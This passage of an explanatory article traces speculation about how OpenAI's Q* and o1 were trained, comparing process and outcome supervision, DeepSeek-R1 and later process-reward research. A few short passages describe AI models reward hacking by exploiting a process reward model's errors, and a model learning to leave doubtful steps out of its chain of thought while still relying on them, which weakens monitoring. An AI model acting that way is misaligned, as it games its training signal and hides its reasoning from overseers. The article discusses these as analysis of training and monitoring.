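where zₜ is the step just written. The model writes N continuations from there, yₙ is the final answer of continuation n, and Ver(yₙ) is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75.

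Lightman's labelers instead judged whether the step itself was correct. In the Game of 24, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct, but if the model can't go back, the step's Q* value is 0 because the remaining numbers, 10, 13 and 13, can't make 24. Conversely, the face-mask solution in Uesato's study contains a false step that still led to the right answer, so that step has a Q* value of 1.

The difference matters less if a developer labels steps automatically. Later groups did this by sampling continuations from each step and checking their final answers. The resulting models, which they also called PRMs, learn to predict success, much as a Q function does. If OpenAI had replaced its human labelers in this way, Q* would have been an apt name for the result. But the method would have been a hybrid of process and outcome supervision, because the step labels would have depended on final answers.

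All of this assumes the name describes the method, but a star can mean other things. Language Log's _Q* = Q + A* ?_ (2023) gives the example of Σ*, the set of all strings over an alphabet. AI Explained relayed a suggestion by Peter Liu of Google DeepMind that the star came from STaR, which would point to outcome supervision.

### Second thoughts after o1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, Lambert initially kept most of his theory. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, he proposed that training had combined rewards for individual steps with a reward for the final answer. If a solution first went wrong at step 9, OpenAI could regenerate it from there. The model could then learn from the difference in rewards between several solutions that were identical up to that point.

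Lambert thought that o1 was also searching while it answered users. At each step it would write several candidates, score them and continue with the best, acting as its own PRM. This would explain the high price of o1-preview, $60 per million output tokens, if the model was no bigger than its predecessors. It would also explain OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rising with test-time compute, since OpenAI could increase the compute by generating more candidates. And it seemed to fit the published examples of o1's reasoning, which were full of hesitations such as "Wait, is that right" that he thought an ordinary language model would be unlikely to write.

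ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, recalled in its *R1-Zero R1 Results Analysis* that it had made a related guess. It had supposed that human experts and automated systems labeled the intermediate steps and that OpenAI trained the model on those labels.

Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter surveyed the possibilities more systematically. They talked to experts, read the public literature and followed the rumors, and identified four "suspects". All four require a program that can check final answers during training.

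| Suspect | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Write many chains of thought, check the answers, train on the successful chains | Very simple, and has worked before | No evidence that it teaches planning or self-correction |
| Process rewards | Use step scores to guide the writing, check the answers, train on the successful chains | Guidance on intermediate steps is effective | May not be enough for planning |
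| Search, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero | Search for solutions, check the answers, train both the generator and its guide | Major successes in other areas of RL | Complex and costly, and OpenAI's comments pointed elsewhere |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction, train on the whole sequence | Teaches correction, and needs only one model afterwards | Complex, with little experimental evidence |

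Rush and Ritter don't name a favorite explanation for o1 in their slides. Rush reportedly leaned towards process rewards, although Deciphr AI's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling (o1)*, a machine-made summary of his talk, reports him saying that many of the experts favored something like learning to correct. The process-rewards explanation still relies partly on outcome supervision, because the step scores guide the model while it writes but the final answer determines which chains it learns from.

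Lambert is among the people thanked in the slides for Rush's talk, and Lambert's next theory started from that talk. Several of these commentators were reading and consulting one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

In December 2024, Lambert argued the opposite in the Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He now thought OpenAI could have built o1 with large-scale RL on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer or running a test on code. The model would write one long chain of thought, without branches or a score for every step.

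For this to work, Lambert had to explain the chart without search. Suppose OpenAI asked o1 the same question a hundred times. Some answers would use more tokens than others because the model's output varies. OpenAI could sort the answers by length and calculate each group's accuracy. With invented numbers, the short answers might be right 30% of the time, the medium ones 50% and the long ones 70%. Averaged over enough questions, this would produce a rising line even if OpenAI couldn't control how long the model thought. The line would show that longer chains of thought succeed more often, but not that extra thinking improves a given answer. Lambert also mentioned a simpler possibility, a prompt that tells the model how long its answer can be.

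His own experiments had undermined another of his September arguments. When his team trained its Tülu 3 model on outcome rewards for much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. So self-questioning could emerge without search or step rewards. He also thought branching and checking one step at a time would be very hard to do reliably in something as messy as language.

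Lambert kept some process supervision in his new proposal, which had language models inspect some of the failed chains, find where they went wrong and write a better next step. He called this "in spirit very close to process rewards", except that it needn't happen at every step. In a footnote he added that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, though he doubted it had scaled them up.

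Opinion moved further in this direction in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model trained mainly with verifiable rewards. Hoogland wrote in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that the answer might be plain guess and check, with "no need for fancy process reward models". According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, attempts to replicate o1 were turning strongly away from explicit search. By April, Ye (2025) was showing students the earlier speculations about o1 in *Emerging Topics in Large Reasoning Models*, with the comments "Not Needed" and "Just RL!" These judgments are about what it takes to build a model like o1. OpenAI built o1 first, and may have used a more complicated method before anyone knew that the simple one was enough.

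## What o1's release, its researchers and open replications show

When OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024, it confirmed two of the commentators' guesses. The company said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale RL to teach the model to think productively in its chain of thought. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI plotted both trends against compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI did not say what it rewarded the model for.

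### The scores and the "learned scoring function"

OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the questions. The results for o1 depended on how many attempts it had:

| How o1 answered | Share solved | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 74% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote of 64 samples | 83% | 12.5 |
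| Best of 1,000 samples, ranked by a "learned scoring function" | 93% | 13.9 |

The bottom row shows best-of-N with N = 1,000, using a scoring function that builds on the verifier Cobbe's team trained in 2021. OpenAI did not say whether this function scored individual steps or whole solutions. Best-of-N's ten-point lead over majority voting is also hard to interpret, because it used 1,000 samples and the vote used only 64.

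OpenAI also described using a learned scoring function at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where a version of o1 with extra training in programming was allowed 50 submissions for each of six problems. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and the system chose 50 using test cases and the scoring function. It scored 213 points, against an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. Ranking finished programs seems closer to outcome supervision, but the function may also have scored the reasoning behind each program, and OpenAI may have used different functions for code and mathematics. In both cases the function selected answers, so its use is little evidence of how OpenAI rewarded the model in training.

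On MATH, o1 solved 94.8% of the problems with one attempt each. Lightman's PRM had reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem. OpenAI appears to have tested o1 on the same 500 problems, and even if it didn't, a gap of almost 17 points would be too large for the choice of problems to explain. The underlying model had probably improved too, so RL can't explain the whole gap. AI Explained had predicted in 2023 that an improved version of Lightman's method would approach 100% on MATH. o1 came close to that score, but it didn't need a verifier to rerank its solutions.

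### What OpenAI would not train into the chain of thought

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, partly for competitive reasons. It also wanted to be able to monitor the chain, for example to look for signs that the model was manipulating someone. OpenAI said this required the model to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto them.

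This pledge is narrower than a promise not to use process supervision. It covers policy compliance, which means following OpenAI's rules on matters such as dangerous requests, and user preferences, which means what people like to read. It doesn't cover whether an arithmetic step is correct, so a PRM could penalize the false step in the face-mask solution without breaking the pledge. OpenAI also partly shaped the content of the chain, since it reported teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them.

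Step rewards fit rather badly with the motive behind the pledge. A model that loses reward for doubtful-looking steps might learn to stop writing them down while still relying on them, which would make its chain of thought less useful to a monitor. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had instead emphasized that rewarding steps people approve of should make the reasoning easier to follow. The change of emphasis is weak evidence that OpenAI had moved away from grading steps.

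### The people and the code names

OpenAI's contributor list for o1 supports the commentators who had followed the project through its staff. *Let's Verify Step by Step* has ten authors, five of whom are on the list. Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever are among the 21 "foundational contributors", and Bowen Baker is listed as a contributor. The list also fits the 2023 reporting. o1's seven research leaders include Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom The Information credited with building Q*, and Łukasz Kaiser, who had reportedly worked on the earlier GPT-Zero project.

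The o1 contributor list is much less useful for distinguishing process supervision from outcome supervision. Cobbe, Kosaraju and Kaiser also co-wrote the 2021 paper on a verifier trained only on final answers. Jason Wei, first author of the chain-of-thought paper, is another foundational contributor. Jonathan Uesato, first author of DeepMind's comparison of the two kinds of supervision, is listed only under safety evaluations.

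There is now good evidence that Q*, Strawberry and o1 refer to one line of work. Bloomberg's Metz (2024) reported on release day that OpenAI called o1 Strawberry internally. Jerry Tworek, the overall lead on o1, left the company in January 2026 and gave a podcast interview a few days later. The episode description, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), says he worked on "Q* before it was Strawberry before it was o1". The Decoder's write-up of the interview, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, gives the same sequence. The wording is the journalists' own and the two accounts aren't independent, but few people were better placed than Tworek to correct it.

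TechCrunch had published a similar history in August 2025. It said that Q*, later called Strawberry, combined language models, RL and test-time computation, and led to o1. TechCrunch credited OpenAI's MathGen team but did not mention process reward models. The team's name was still in use after the merger that Reuters reported in 2023. Alexander Wei, a core contributor to o1, told Scientific American in 2025 that he was on "a team at OpenAI called MathGen".

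### How the researchers described the method

Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at math, and that the team had built "various different bespoke systems" for this. Then a model trained with o1's method outscored them all. He didn't list the systems, but a PRM choosing among 1,860 solutions is an obvious candidate. If he meant that one, he saw o1's method as a departure from it.

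The new model's chains of thought struck Lightman most. When the model got stuck, it would write something like "Wait, this is wrong" and look for another approach. Lightman had doubted that he would ever see this backtracking from a model that only predicts the next token. Noam Brown said that the team had often discussed how to produce such behavior. Eventually they tried simply letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and backtracking and self-correction appeared "almost emergently". Brown called this a "clean, scalable approach".

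That sounds more like RL on final answers than a tree of separately scored steps. But Brown did not rule out step scores, and neither researcher described the reward. Lightman also mentioned "a bunch of fixes and changes" along the way. When an interviewer asked whether the method stayed the same for problems whose answers are hard to check, Lightman talked about learning from how people used o1.

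Brown pointed out that AlphaGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, worked for Go but not for poker, whereas o1's way of thinking for longer applied to many kinds of problem. He clearly did not regard tree search as the key to o1, though he didn't say that OpenAI had avoided it in training.

OpenAI's former research head, Bob McGrew, dated the serious work on reasoning to 2021, the year GPT-Zero began, according to The Information. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he said copying human reasoning wasn't enough because people publish their conclusions but seldom the thoughts that led to them, so the model "had to figure it out for itself" how to guide a chain of thought. His argument is against imitation, which process supervision doesn't require. The labelers for PRM800K marked steps that a model had written, and a developer could use such marks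 as rewards while leaving the model free to find its own way of reasoning.

Three more o1 researchers spoke at an OpenAI Forum event in October 2024. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), they described how the model used reinforcement learning to learn to break problems into sub-steps and correct its errors. This doesn't establish that OpenAI used process supervision, because a model can learn to write in steps without anyone scoring them.

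### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek described a working recipe in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a large language model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it no human-written reasoning to copy. For each question, training worked like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
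2. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases, and assigns a reward rᵢ.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group, using Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where std is the standard deviation.
4. Training makes solutions with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct solution gets an Aᵢ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every step in a solution gets the same value, so a faulty step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as a sound one. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but that reward cancels out once every solution in the group does so.

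During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74% that OpenAI had announced for o1. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The model's chains of thought grew longer although length was not rewarded, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered its work. R1-Zero, like Lambert's Tülu 3, was trained without step rewards, so the backtracking that Lightman saw in o1 is not evidence that o1 was trained with them.

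R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward applies to the chain of thought but does not depend on whether the steps are correct, and it slightly reduced performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. On the 2025 exam, held after R1 was trained, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%.

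DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have already picked up reasoning from them. To test whether this explained the results, its researchers applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. That score is far below o1's, but the improvement suggests that RL was doing more than bringing out copied reasoning.

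DeepSeek had tried process reward models too, and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates the process.

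The scale of the training makes these problems worse. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions, roughly 70 times as many as the labelers for PRM800K had marked. Checking final answers takes almost no computation, but a PRM would have had to be run on every solution. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which is consistent with Lightman's results, but it didn't think their benefit in large-scale RL was worth the extra computation.

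DeepSeek's attempt at Monte Carlo tree search failed for other reasons. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a chess player can move. When the researchers limited how far the search could expand from each point, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a model that could judge partial solutions accurately enough to guide the search. DeepSeek says these failures don't rule out building a good reasoning model with either approach.

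Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Like R1, it competed with the best models of the time and used neither PRMs nor Monte Carlo tree search. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 5* that, within a month, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project had published the code, data and weights for a training run of the same type with simple rule-based rewards.

These replications show that a model like o1 can be trained without step rewards, but OpenAI may still have used them. OpenAI started earlier, with weaker models. Lambert notes that several sources think this kind of RL became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards, and DeepSeek's attempts with its first small models failed. If OpenAI's 2023 models were near that threshold, step rewards might have given them help that R1 didn't need. As late as June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)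 described OpenAI as "believed to use" PRMs alongside outcome rewards. It based this mainly on OpenAI's published PRM research, the same evidence that commentators had in 2023.

### Process rewards since R1

Researchers kept working on process rewards after R1, and by 2026 several groups had found ways to make them help. The largest of these gains comes from *PRIME* (2026), which compared two rewards for training the same base models. One reward depended only on the final answer, while the other also depended on whether a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the reasoning valid.

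| Base model | Test | Final answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of all tests | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Average of all tests | 43.2% | 47.1% |

The researchers' explanation is that rewarding only answers also reinforces lucky guesses. This is the old face-mask problem, and correcting it here made a real difference. But the trained models were small and scored far below R1, and the model that judged them was many times larger. We can't tell from this result whether a leading developer, with no stronger model to use as a judge, would gain as much.

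*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that simply adding a PRM's scores to the reward can reinforce fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method uses the final answer to sort solutions into groups and corrects for the PRM's tendency to overrate the wrong ones, so the PRM's scores matter only relative to other solutions. The gains came from this correction and from giving less weight to erratic scores, not from the process rewards alone. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same concern and tries to add feedback on steps without losing the reliability of answer-checking. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another method, which rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program works.

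The two kinds of supervision have also become harder to tell apart. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model to judge solutions by writing out its reasoning, marking every step, and then giving a verdict on the final answer. They rewarded only the verdict, but the model also got better at checking the steps. Uesato's ORM had apparently also learned to check steps from outcomes alone in 2022. So even if OpenAI had disclosed that it trained its scoring function only on outcomes, the function might still have learned to check steps.

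### How the predictions fared

OpenAI has confirmed the two broadest predictions about Q* and has not directly contradicted any of the more specific ones.

| Prediction | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the model's reasoning | Confirmed | OpenAI's announcement of o1 |
| More test-time compute | Confirmed | OpenAI's announcement of o1 |
| A PRM in training | Undisclosed | R1 and Kimi k1.5 did without one |
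| Explicit tree search | Undisclosed | Brown's remarks point away from it |
| Offline RL | Undisclosed | OpenAI said only that the RL was "large-scale" |
| Steps labeled by AI | Undisclosed | Lightman called early results inconclusive in July 2023 |
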